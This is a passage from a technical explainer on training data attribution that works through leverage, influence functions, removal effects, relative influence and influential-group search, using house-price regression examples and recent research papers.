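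The variation between training runs can easily be larger than the effect of deleting one observation. Suppose the valuation of a house varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 thousand dollars, and deleting one sale lowers the average valuation by 500 dollars. With $R$ independent runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/R}$ thousand dollars. Reducing the standard error to 250 dollars, half the effect, takes 800 runs with the sale and 800 without it.

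Researchers can reduce the number of runs by pairing them, so that the models trained on the full and reduced datasets start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order. *LoRIF* (2026) does this to test single deletions on a small language model. Checking 50 deleted examples with 50 seeds still took 2,550 training runs, even with only 1,024 text sequences.

Testing more queries does not remove the need to retrain more models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all queries tested on one retrained model share its random errors, so their results are not independent. The attribution scores can also vary randomly, for instance because TRAK compresses gradients with a random matrix. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the training data was enough to make the scores of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK inconsistent.

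A low correlation with retraining therefore doesn't prove that a method is bad. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that single-deletion tests are noisy but not invalid, and that common methods approximate the effect well when the distributions of outcomes are compared over many runs. More runs would remove the noise, but they wouldn't remove another possible cause of low correlation. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that influence functions, as computed in practice, can track the response of a model that stays close to its current state instead of the effect of retraining from scratch.

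Mlodozeniec and colleagues also try to explain why predictions vary between training runs. In a simulated regression with one input, deleting observation 30 shifted the average prediction at a chosen query the most. Deleting observation 31 shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A test based on averages would miss the importance of observation 31, even though without it the user could no longer rely on any single trained model.

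### Matching the score to the question

If an owner asks which past sales make up a valuation, contributions are the right score, provided the valuation can be split exactly among the sales. If a sale price may be wrong, that sale's weight shows how much a correction would change the valuation. With trees, a large correction may change the groups, so refitting the model is worthwhile.

An owner who asks what the valuation would be without a particular sale needs the removal effect. Least squares and kernel ridge regression have an exact formula for it. For other models, the practical approach is to shortlist sales with influence functions or weights, then retrain without each one in turn. With a neural network, the analyst also has to decide whether the question is about the model in use or the average model that the same training procedure would produce. A derivative through the actual training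 run, as in MAGIC, suits the model in use, and retraining with many seeds suits the average model.

Measuring influence on the loss over a set of sales with trusted prices is a better way to find records that make the model worse.

Someone who wants a small set of houses that reproduces the model's predictions can use surrogate coefficients, as long as the surrogate is accurate near the houses of interest. A buyer who only wants comparable sales can find them with a nearest-neighbour search and doesn't need attribution scores.

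## Why do influential observations lie in sparse regions and near the edges of the data?

An observation with many close neighbours is replaceable. If an estate agent deletes one of fifty sales of nearly identical flats, the other forty-nine still show what such a flat is worth. But without the only sale of a farmhouse, the model has to value farmhouses using sales of flats. This is consistent with Ghidini and colleagues' finding that their kernel surrogate's scores were highest in sparse regions and at the boundary of the data. The farmhouse may have few neighbours, and it may also lie far from the average house. These properties often occur together, but different models respond to different ones.

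### Isolation and distance from the centre

Suppose a dataset has a single input, with five observations at x = −10, five at x = +10, and one at x = 0. The observation at 0 is the most isolated, but it lies exactly at the centre.

In a straight-line fit, an observation's leverage (the weight of its outcome in its own fitted value) is 1/n plus a term that grows with its squared distance from the mean input. The leverage is 1/11 ≈ 0.09 for the middle observation and 1/11 + 100/1000 ≈ 0.19 for each of the others. So the isolated middle observation has the lowest leverage. The other ten already determine the line on both sides of it, and a straight line can't bend to fit one outcome in the middle.

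Kernel ridge regression gives the opposite result if the kernel is narrow. With the kernel $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, $\sigma = 2$ and a penalty of 0.1, observations 10 units apart have a similarity of practically zero, so the fit at each location depends only on the outcomes recorded there. If a location has $m$ observations, the fitted value is the sum of their outcomes divided by $m + 0.1$, and each observation there has a leverage of $1/(m + 0.1)$, which is 0.91 for the observation at 0 and 0.20 for each of the others.

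The removal effects differ even more. If all eleven outcomes are 10, deleting one of the five observations at x = 10 lowers the fitted value there from 9.80 to 9.76. Deleting the observation at 0 lowers the fitted value there from 9.09 to zero, because no other observation provides information about that location.

Widening the kernel moves the model gradually from one pattern to the other.

| Model | Leverage at x = 0 | Leverage at x = ±10 |
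|---|---|---|
| Kernel, σ = 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Kernel, σ = 20 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Kernel, σ = 40 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Straight line | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The sum of the leverages measures how flexible the fit is. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) calls this sum the effective dimensionality of kernel ridge regression. It is 2.87 for the narrowest kernel here and 1.97 for the widest, which is close to the sum of 2 for a straight line with two coefficients. High leverage therefore comes mostly from distance from the centre in a stiff model and from having few close neighbours in a flexible one.

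### Leverage as a power of the density

Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, worked out how fast leverage rises as data become sparser. They start from a different way of writing leverage. Among all functions $f$ that equal 1 at the observation's own input $x_i$, find the one with the lowest cost

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j)^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|^2,$$

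where the norm $\|f\|$ measures how large and rough $f$ is by the kernel's standards. The leverage of observation $i$ is 1 divided by this lowest cost. The best function is the curve that the model would fit if observation $i$ had outcome 1 and all others had outcome 0, scaled up until it reaches 1 at $x_i$.

The objective is small if a function can rise to 1 at $x_i$ while staying near zero at the other observations, without being too rough. With the narrow kernel above, a single bump of height 1 is enough. A bump centred on the observation at 0 gives an objective of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A bump centred on x = 10 passes through five observations and gives 5.1. Dividing 1 by these values gives 0.91 and 0.20 again.

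The same calculation explains the straight line, which has no penalty. A line that equals 1 at x = 10 can tilt so that it is almost zero at x = −10, and the smallest possible sum of its squared values at the observations is 5.24. Tilting a line that equals 1 at x = 0 increases this sum, because the squares grow more at one end than they shrink at the other. The best choice is therefore the constant 1, which gives a sum of 11.

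For a large sample, Pauwels and colleagues replace the sum with an average over the density $p$ of the inputs. They call the minimum value of the objective at a location $z$ the regularized Christoffel function, after a similar function in the theory of polynomials. Their theorem describes how this function behaves as the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero.

The idea of the proof is that a small penalty makes the best bump very narrow, so only the density close to $z$ matters. If the density is roughly constant there, dividing the whole cost by $p(z)$ turns the problem into one with a density of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda/p(z)$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the lowest cost when the density is 1 everywhere. Then the cost at $z$ should be close to

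$$p(z)\,D\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{p(z)}\right).$$

To prove this, Pauwels and colleagues bound the true minimum from above and below. The best bump for a constant density gives an upper bound, because it equals 1 at $z$ and the minimum is taken over all such functions. Ignoring all data outside a small ball around $z$ gives a lower bound, because leaving data out can only lower the minimum. The two bounds meet as the penalty shrinks.

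The remaining step is to find $D$, which depends on the kernel. For kernels that penalise derivatives up to order $s$, with $d$ input variables and $s > d/2$, it is proportional to $\lambda^{d/(2s)}$. Substituting this and inverting the cost gives

$$\text{leverage} \;\propto\; p(z)^{\,d/(2s) - 1}.$$

The exponent is negative, so leverage falls as density rises.

We can check this result for one input and a penalty on the slope ($d = 1$, $s = 1$). A bump of height 1 and width $h$ covers an amount of data proportional to $p\,h$. Its slope is about $1/h$ over a width of $h$, so its roughness, the integral of the squared slope, is about $1/h$. The sum $p\,h + \lambda/h$ is smallest at $h = \sqrt{\lambda/p}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\lambda p}$. Leverage is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, and an observation in a region with a hundredth of the density has ten times the leverage. The bump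 that minimizes the sum is ten times as wide there but covers only a tenth as many observations.

The strength of the effect varies considerably with $d$ and $s$. Reducing the density to a hundredth multiplies the leverage by about 32 with one input and $s = 2$, but by only about three with six inputs and $s = 4$.

The theorem concerns unlimited data and a shrinking penalty, and the order of these limits matters in applying it to real data. In a finite sample, a penalty that is too small lets the curve pass through every distinct observation, so all their leverages approach 1, whatever the density. Pauwels and colleagues warn about this and chose the penalty by trial and error in their experiments.

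They also suspect that the result fails for the Gaussian kernel, which the examples above use. In their simulations with that kernel, a jump in the density changed the leverage well beyond the jump's immediate surroundings. The direction of the effect is the same, but the exact power law may not hold.

Chen and Yang (2021), in *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression*, later turned the link into a practical method. They estimate the density at each observation and calculate the leverage from it, which avoids inverting the large table of similarities. They use the same exponent as the earlier theorem and prove that the relative error vanishes as the sample grows.

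Their tests are good evidence that density also explains most of the variation in leverage on real data. They used three public datasets of 9,568 to 17,898 observations and compared each observation's estimated share of the total leverage with its true share. On the dataset with the widest spread, the ratio of the two was between 0.77 and 1.26 for the middle 90% of observations. Estimating an equal share for every observation instead widened that range to between 0.53 and 1.63.

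### At the edge itself

The theorem of Pauwels and colleagues covers locations inside the data, where the density is positive and continuous, and locations outside, with no data around them. Outside, the lowest cost shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda$, much faster than inside, so a new observation there would have far more leverage. The theorem does not cover the boundary, where Pauwels and colleagues expect the rate to depend heavily on the boundary's shape. They expect this because, in the polynomial version of the problem on a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the rate differs between corners, edges and faces.

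Chen and Yang do not settle the question, because their proof requires every observation to lie some distance inside the data. In their simulations, the errors were larger near the boundary and in a small, sparse cluster.

With one input, the difference between the edge and the interior can be calculated for penalised splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, with a penalty on roughness. *Local Asymptotics of P-splines* (2012) derives the weights such a curve gives to evenly spaced observations in a large sample. With a penalty based on second derivatives, an observation's weight in its own fitted value is four times as large at the edge (proportional to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$) as in the interior ($1/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.35$). With a penalty based on third derivatives, the formulas give a ratio of six.

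The data in this example are as dense at the edge as in the middle, so sparsity cannot explain the edge observation's higher leverage. Having neighbours on one side only partly explains it, because with one input and $s = 2$, halving the density on both sides would raise leverage by a factor of only $2^{3/4} \approx 1.7$.

The bump argument accounts for the rest. A bump in the interior has to come back down on both sides, but a bump at the edge has only one side. If the penalty is on the slope, this halves both the misfit to the other data and the roughness penalty, so leverage doubles. If the penalty is on the second derivative, the curve can also tilt at the edge without adding to the penalty, like the straight line in the two-cluster example, and leverage quadruples.

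This boundary effect does not reach far into the data, because the extra part of the weights decays exponentially with distance from the boundary, according to *A unified framework for spline estimators* (2016). With many inputs, however, a large share of the data can be close to some boundary. If observations are spread evenly over a cube and "close" means within 5% of an input's range from either end, 19% of them are close to a boundary with two inputs and 65% with ten.

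In practice, the two effects usually add up, since most real data thin out towards the edge.

### How far a leaf reaches

Trees behave differently because they average whole groups. Suppose a tree splits eight houses by size into four leaves of two, and their floor areas are 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110, 150 and 200 square metres. The cuts lie halfway between neighbouring houses, at 103, 107 and 130. Every house has a weight of 1/2 in its own fitted value, so leverage is the same everywhere.

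The leaves cover very different ranges, though. The leaf with the houses of 104 and 106 square metres sets the predicted price of houses between 103 and 107. The leaf with the two largest houses sets it for everything above 130, including a mansion of 500 square metres. The houses of 100 and 102 square metres set it for everything below 103, although they lie in the dense part of the data.

An observation in a sparse region therefore determines predictions for more possible queries, and one at the edge also determines predictions for every query beyond it. A straight line would extrapolate to the mansion, with weights that keep growing as the query moves away from the data. The tree's weights stay at 1/2 for each of the two largest houses, no matter how large the queried house is.

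A random forest smooths the boundaries between leaves but keeps this pattern. Suppose its trees use only floor area and keep splitting until each leaf holds a single sale. About 63% of the bootstrap samples contain the largest house, and in those trees it alone determines the predicted price of any larger house. The second-largest house does so in about 23% of the trees and the third-largest in about 9%. These percentages are the houses' weights in the forest's prediction for every query beyond the edge of the data. An interior house also has a weight of about 63% at its own location, but its weight drops quickly as the query moves towards its neighbours.

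Whether this wide reach matters depends on which queries people make. If new houses resemble past ones, the four leaves receive about equal numbers of queries, because they hold equal numbers of sales. The two largest houses then affect no more valuations than any other houses do. If the agency starts to sell mansions, they affect a much larger share.

### Why greedy selection picks the ends

The surrogate scores of Ghidini and colleagues tend to be higher near the edges of the data for a reason related to leverage, though they don't measure leverage itself. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the observation where the surrogate's error is largest and then refits the coefficients.

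Suppose a black box predicts 1 for each of five evenly spaced observations at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The kernel again has $\sigma = 2$, and the tolerance is 10%. All the errors are equal at the start, so let the algorithm pick the middle observation first. The bump centred there leaves errors of 0.22 at x = 1 and x = 3, and of 0.63 at the two ends. The algorithm therefore picks one end next, refits, and then picks the other. The remaining errors are about 0.04, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

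The final coefficients are 0.85 at each end and 0.38 in the middle, so the scores are 1 for the ends and 0.45 for the middle. The middle coefficient is smaller because bumps on both sides already supply part of the prediction there, while each end has bumps on only one side. The function and the data density don't explain the difference, since the function is constant and the data are no sparser at the ends.

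When an observation is isolated, no others help account for the black box's prediction there, so its coefficient has to equal the entire prediction. Its score is therefore high unless that prediction is close to zero.

Selecting the least covered observation without using the black box's predictions also favours sparse regions, because the selected observations are spread evenly over the space. If 990 of 1,000 observations lie in one half of the space and 10 in the other, about half of the first few selected come from those 10. Some of the pattern in the possum and simulated data therefore comes from the selection method and would appear for almost any regressor.

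### Errors in dense regions

The effect of removing an observation depends on its residual as well as its leverage. In the two-cluster example with the narrow kernel, suppose a typing error changes one of the five outcomes at x = 10 from 10 to 100. The fitted value there rises from 9.80 to 27.45. Deleting the faulty observation changes that fitted value by 17.7, while deleting the correct observation at 0 changes the fitted value at 0 by 9.1. The faulty observation has the larger effect even though its leverage is 0.20, compared with 0.91 for the observation at 0.

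An error in a dense region also affects the predictions that people request most often. At an isolated location, the same error would have a larger effect, raising the fitted value by 82, but fewer queries would fall there. If errors in the outcomes are equally likely for every observation, most of them will be where most of the data are. A list of influential observations from a messy dataset may therefore contain many ordinary houses with wrong prices.

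### When there are many inputs

The difference between the centre and the edge shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If each of $d$ inputs varies independently with a standard normal distribution, an observation's squared distance from the centre averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The standard deviation is as large as the average for two inputs, 10% of it for 200 inputs and 1% for 20,000. Nearly all observations are then about equally far from the centre, and their leverages become similar. The leverages don't become small, though, and still average 0.5 in a least-squares fit with twice as many observations as coefficients.

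*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives what determines an observation's influence in linear models with a ridge penalty, when the numbers of observations and inputs are both large and their ratio is fixed. It measures influence by the squared distance the coefficients move when one observation is removed.

Deleting observation $i$ moves the coefficients by approximately

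$$\frac{1}{n}\,\ell_i'\,H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of its loss with respect to its fitted value and $H_{(-i)}$ is the Hessian of the average penalised loss without it. With so many inputs, the length of $H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i$ is almost the same for every observation, so the squared distance is nearly a constant times $(\ell_i')^2$. For squared error, $\ell_i'$ is the residual with its sign reversed. The ranking by influence is then simply the ranking by the size of the residual, and the position of an observation hardly matters.

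Influence is very uneven across observations. For a linear relationship with normally distributed noise, Cui finds that the influences are distributed like the square of a normal variable. The top 5% of observations then account for about 28% of the total influence.

The argument for squared error is not fully proved. Cui's main theorem assumes a loss with bounded derivatives, which squared error lacks, and the version with noisy outcomes is a conjecture. Cui expects the first restriction to be a technicality, which seems reasonable. The assumption that inputs are independent and have equal variance matters more in practice, because real tables rarely satisfy it. A mansion tends to have a large floor area, many rooms and bathrooms, and a large garden, so it stays far from the centre of the data however many columns the table has.

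Cui's conjecture also covers inputs whose scale varies between observations. The squared residual is then multiplied by the square of that observation's scale, so distance from the centre matters again. An analyst with many inputs should calculate the leverages before assuming that they are equal.

### The same outliers for many queries

An observation with high leverage and a large residual can dominate the explanations of very different predictions. The earlier five-point regression has inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. According to the exact removal formula, removing the observation at x = 10 changes the prediction more than removing any other observation for every query from 0 to 20, except those between about 1.6 and 2.9. If an agent explained each of a hundred valuations by its most influential sale, most clients might see the same unusual house.

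Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits and used influence functions to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. They found only 2,704 different training images. The model gave their correct labels an average probability of only 0.17, so most were outliers or mislabelled.

The cause is visible in the formula. The influence of observation $i$ on the loss at query $q$ is

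$$I_{q,i} = g_q'\,H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $g_q$ is the slope of the query's loss and the other symbols are as in the derivation of influence functions. If the vector $H^{-1}g_i$, which describes how the observation moves the parameters, is very long, the product is large for almost any query, even if the directions hardly match.

Barshan and colleagues therefore compare observations by how much they change the query's loss for the same total change to the model. Their method, relative influence, has two versions:

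$$\frac{I_{q,i}}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I_{q,i}}{\sqrt{I_{i,i}}}.$$

The first version fixes the movement of the parameters, and the second the expected squared change in the loss over all cases. Both amount to comparing directions and ignoring lengths.

With the second version, the most helpful images for the 10,000 queries included 8,776 different images, and the average probability of their correct labels was 0.94. The results were similar for a small convolutional network on photographs, with 8,336 different images compared with 2,279 with the first version. In another test, a network classified surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Nasikan and Jugai, while relative influence returned names such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

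Barshan and colleagues also removed the top image for each of 100 queries and retrained the digit model.

| Method for choosing the image | Change in the query's loss | Movement of the parameters | Change in the training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, second version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
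| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The image chosen by relative influence had about four fifths as much effect on the query as the image chosen by the influence function, and around a tenth as much effect on everything else. The standard errors in the first column are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the apparently smaller effect on the query could be chance. The nearest neighbour had about half the effect of the image chosen by the influence function.

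All these tests used classifiers. For a linear regression, the formula can be worked out by hand, and the result is less flattering. The slope $g_i$ is the residual times the inputs, so the residual appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. For a given query, the second version then ranks observations by the size of

$$\frac{w_i(x)}{\sqrt{h_i}},$$

the observation's weight divided by the square root of its leverage. The outcomes no longer matter at all. A house with a badly wrong price gets the same rank as it would with the right one, as long as its residual is not exactly zero.

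In the five-point example, this makes each observation the top one for queries near it. Within the range of the data, the observation at x = 1 ranks first for queries below 1.5, x = 2 from 1.5 to 2.5, x = 3 from 2.5 to 3.5, x = 4 from 3.5 to 5.9, and x = 10 above 5.9. A nearest-neighbour search would return similar results. The two lists differ more in more complex models. For the digit model, 26% to 35% of the top images were also nearest neighbours, and for the convolutional network only about 3% to 6% were.

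Relative influence also takes more computation than ordinary influence, which requires one product with the inverse Hessian for each query. The denominators in relative influence require one such product for each training observation, although an analyst can store and reuse them for later queries. For larger models, Barshan and colleagues approximate the denominators.

Relative influence suits a client who wants to see relevant cases. The ordinary score is better for someone who is looking for errors or wants to know how the prediction would change without a certain sale. Barshan and colleagues say that a data scientist with dubious data may want to see both lists. They did not test whether users find the examples picked by relative influence more convincing.

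### Edge observations and data quality

High leverage means that an observation's inputs are unusual for the model in question. *Nyström landmark sampling and regularized Christoffel functions* (2019) mentions that researchers use high leverage to detect outliers. The inputs may be unusual because they contain an error. If a clerk types a floor area of 1,200 square metres instead of 120, an ordinary flat moves from the middle of the data to the far edge. Checking high-leverage rows for such mistakes takes little effort and is worthwhile.

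You can't detect a wrong outcome from leverage, because in a linear or kernel model with fixed settings leverage doesn't depend on the outcomes. Residuals don't help much for isolated observations either. If the observation at 0 in the two-cluster example has an outcome of 100 instead of 10, the narrow-kernel model predicts 90.9 there, so the residual is only 9.1. The same error at x = 10 leaves a residual of 72.5.

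Refitting the model without the isolated observation does not show whether that observation is accurate, because the model then predicts zero at that location whether the true value is 10 or 100. A straight line fitted to the other observations does use them to predict the value there, but comparing the isolated observation with that prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the relationship is straight.

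A high score at the edge shows that predictions there depend on very few observations, so they should have wider error margins. It does not show whether the observation is a mistake or the most valuable one in the data. Checking the original sale document can reveal a typing error, but a second, similar sale is even more useful. In the two-cluster example, adding another observation at 0 would lower the first one's leverage from 0.91 to 0.48, and a large gap between their outcomes would show up in both residuals.

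## What can explanations of single predictions say about the whole model?

Explanations of single predictions can give a wrong picture of the whole model even if each one is exact. An estate agent who has read the explanations of ten valuations, for example, will probably start to generalise, and might conclude that the model relies on recent sales and that a few large houses in the north of the city matter a lot.

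If a model's predictions are weighted sums of training outcomes, the weights form a matrix with one row per prediction and one column per training observation. Each row explains one prediction. Describing the whole model requires combining many rows, and the result depends on how the analyst combines them.

### Two models that share a row

The line fitted to five observations (inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4) gives each of them a weight of 0.20 at x = 4, the mean input. A model that ignores the input and always predicts the average outcome also gives each observation a weight of 0.20, so at x = 4 the two models have the same weights, contributions and prediction (2.80). At x = 10, the line predicts 4.48 and gives the last observation a weight of 0.92, while the other model still predicts 2.80 with equal weights.

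Removal effects would distinguish these two models even at x = 4. Deleting the observation at x = 10 raises the line's prediction at x = 4 to 4.00 and lowers the constant model's to 2.50.

The number of rows an analyst needs depends on the model. A straight line's weights change linearly with the query, so two rows determine all the others. The observation at x = 10 has a weight of −0.04 at x = 2 and 0.32 at x = 5, an increase of 0.12 per unit, so its weight at x = 8 is 0.68. This calculation requires knowing that the model is a line, because a more flexible model could match both rows and have completely different weights at x = 8. A single tree has one row for each leaf, and a forest of several hundred trees can have a different row for almost every query.

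A small sample of explanations can easily miss rare cases. Suppose a model behaves differently in a region that receives 1% of the queries. Twenty randomly chosen explanations have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing that region, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of including it. In practice, people tend to explain the valuations that a client has complained about rather than a random sample.

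### Adding up the columns

In least squares with an intercept, adding up each observation's weights over all the training predictions cannot rank the observations, because they all get the same total. Moving the whole line up or down cannot improve the fit, so the residuals sum to zero and the fitted values have the same total as the outcomes. If one outcome rises by 1, the total of the fitted values therefore also rises by 1. That rise equals the sum of the observation's weights, so each observation's weights sum to one.

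The same argument applies to boosting with squared-error loss. Boosting starts from the average outcome, so the residuals sum to zero, and replacing residuals with their leaf means preserves their sum. Geertsema and Lu prove the result by induction over the trees and describe it as every training observation having equal aggregate influence. That description holds only if the weights keep their signs and are summed over the training inputs. Every tree must also train on all the data, because an observation gets no weight from the leaf averages of a tree that did not train on it.

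Squaring the weights first breaks the tie. The hat matrix $H$ is symmetric, and $HH = H$, because fitting a line to values that already lie on a line returns the same values. The sum of the squared weights in column $i$ is therefore

$$(H'H)_{ii} = (HH)_{ii} = H_{ii} = h_i,$$

the observation's leverage. The table shows several ways to combine the same 25 weights from the five-point regression. The last column counts how often an observation has the largest weight in a row, leaving out the row for x = 4, where all five are equal.

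| x | Sum of weights | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | Sum of contributions | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 4 | 1 |

The observation at x = 10 ranks first by absolute or squared weights, but the one at x = 1 has the largest weight in the most rows. Summing the contributions is the least useful method because each column of weights sums to one, so the total equals the observation's own outcome. With house prices, this method would always rank the most expensive sale first.

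If every outcome contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then observation $i$'s noise adds a total variance of $h_i\sigma^2$ to the fitted values, because its squared weights sum to $h_i$. In boosting, an observation's squared weights need not sum to its leverage. In the earlier example with two trees and four observations, each observation has a leverage of 0.5, but its squared weights sum to 0.375.

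An observation's average weight also depends on the choice of queries. For a straight line, the average weight over any set of queries equals the weight at the average query. If new queries average x = 8, the observation at x = 10 has an average weight of 0.68 and the one at x = 1 has −0.04, although their average weights over the training data are equal.

### Effects that do not add up

Removal effects are harder to combine than weights, because deleting one observation may have little effect while a similar one remains. The earlier six-point example has two copies of the observation at x = 10. Deleting both raises the prediction at x = 5 by 2.00, but the effects of deleting each one alone add up to only 0.16.

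The argument behind the exact removal formula also works for the pair. Deleting both copies has the same effect as lowering both outcomes by $d$, the gap between their outcome and the value that the other four observations predict. Each copy has a weight of $h = 0.479$ in its own fitted value and the same weight in the other's, so the fitted value moves by $2hd$. The residual is therefore $e = d - 2hd$, and

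$$d = \frac{e}{1 - 2h} = \frac{-0.25}{0.0417} = -6.$$

For one copy, the denominator is $1 - h = 0.521$ and the gap is only −0.48. For any group $S$, the change in the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_{(-S)}(x) - \hat{y}(x) = -w_S(x)'(I - H_{SS})^{-1}e_S,$$

where $w_S(x)$ and $e_S$ list the members' weights and residuals, and $H_{SS}$ is the part of the hat matrix that covers the group. If the members have no weight in one another's fitted values, $H_{SS}$ is diagonal and the single effects do add up.

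This is the masking problem again. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) lists several older remedies from robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data. Gray and Ling (1984) searched for groups using the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix. Atkinson (1986) used least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual instead of the sum, to find possible outliers and then checked them one at a time. In the six-point example, the line y = x has a median squared residual of zero because it fits four of the six points exactly. Both copies have residuals of −6 from this line, so they are easy to spot.

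Influence functions have the same weakness. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' individual estimates, which is 0.08 for the two copies. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining itself. The approximation assumes that the parameters respond linearly to changes in the observations' weights, and that the quantity of interest responds linearly to the parameters.

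Heo and colleagues correct the assumption about the quantity of interest. They add a term for each pair of observations,

$$u_a' H_f u_b,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the estimated parameter shifts from the two observations and $H_f$ is the second derivative of the quantity of interest. For a squared-error loss, the term is the product of the two residuals times a measure of how similar the inputs are. Two similar houses that both sold for more than their fitted values reinforce each other, while a similar pair with residuals of opposite signs partly cancels.

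On six combinations of dataset and classifier, the corrected scores were much better than plain sums at ranking groups by the effect of retraining without them. But if the quantity of interest is the prediction, the correction doesn't change the estimate of 0.08 for the two copies at x = 10, because a linear regression's prediction is linear in its coefficients and so $H_f$ is zero. The whole error in this example comes from how the coefficients respond to the deletion.

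*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the response of the parameters. It splits a group into clusters of observations that push the parameters in similar directions, then gives each cluster's estimated effect its own multiplier, using the loss curvature minus the group's share. For the two copies, a single cluster is enough. Without damping, the multiplier is $1/(1 - 2h) = 24$, which turns the estimate (0.083 when rounded) into exactly 2.00.

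The clusters also reveal large opposing effects that nearly cancel in the total. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Choi and colleagues took 100 random groups, each with 10% of the training images, and split each group into two clusters. In the group they show in detail, the clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across all the groups, the two clusters' patterns of effects were almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

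On a task with dog and fish images, replacing a single multiplier for the whole group with separate multipliers for two clusters raised the R² from 0.891 to 0.945. On the digits, the R² only rose from 0.993 to 0.995. Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with a numerical solution that keeps the network close to its trained state, so these figures do not measure agreement with retraining from scratch.

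The error also depends on the size of the group. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that when a random group is deleted, the error of a Newton step grows in proportion to the number of deleted observations. The error of influence functions grows with the 3/2 power of that number once the group is much larger than the number of features, so doubling the group nearly triples the error. For the worst possible group of that size, doubling the group roughly quadruples even the Newton step's error.

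### Searching for an influential group

All these formulas assume the analyst already knows which group to test. Checking every group is rarely possible. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking all groups of 10 among 100 observations would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

A search for the most influential group of observations can fail if it adds them one at a time. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) analyses such greedy methods for linear regression. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential group of three does not contain the most influential single point. A greedy search picks that point first and never drops it, so it cannot find that group.

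They offer a faster search for the effect on one regression coefficient. Let $\tilde{x}_i$ be the input of interest after subtracting the part that the other variables predict, and $r_i$ the residual. The coefficient changes by

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-S)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{x}_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} \tilde{x}_i^2}.$$

A group can have a large ratio because its members strongly affect the coefficient (the numerator) or because little information remains without them (the denominator). The algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest ratio. It scores each observation by $\tilde{x}_i r_i + \eta\,\tilde{x}_i^2$, picks the $k$ observations with the highest scores, and uses the ratio for that group as the next guess. It stops when the group no longer changes. Each round takes time proportional to the number of observations, and the final group is guaranteed to have the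 largest ratio.

To search the six-point example for the pair whose removal raises the slope the most, we reverse the sign of $\tilde{x}_i r_i$. With $\eta = 0$, the observation at x = 4 and the two copies tie with scores of 1.25. Suppose the algorithm picks x = 4 and one copy. Setting $\eta$ to their ratio, 2.5/54 ≈ 0.046, gives scores of 1.30 for x = 4 and 2.41 for each copy. The algorithm now picks both copies, whose ratio is 2.5/30 ≈ 0.083. Another round returns the same pair, so the search ends.

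It finds the right pair but badly underestimates the effect. The ratio gives an increase in slope from 0.25 to 0.33, but refitting the line raises it to 1.00. The formula keeps $\tilde{x}_i$ fixed, so here it measures every input from the old mean of 5, although the mean of the remaining inputs is 2.5. Konrad and Kuschnig state this condition, which makes little difference when the group is a small part of a large dataset. Refitting the model without the group is still worthwhile before quoting a number.

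### When the top ten say little

Software usually displays only the observations with the largest weights, which works well if a few observations have most of the weight. Suppose a valuation of 240 thousand dollars is a weighted sum of 2,000 sale prices, with weights that sum to one, and the ten largest weights are 0.2% each. Each is four times the average weight, but together they make up only 2% of the total. If those ten houses sold for 300 thousand on average, a reader might conclude that the model compares the house with expensive ones. But the other 1,990 sales, whose weighted average is about 239 thousand, determine nearly the whole valuation.

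The order of such a list is also unstable, because small changes in nearly equal weights can rearrange it. When a model's rows spread weight almost evenly over many sales, a few named sales therefore give little basis for generalising about the model.

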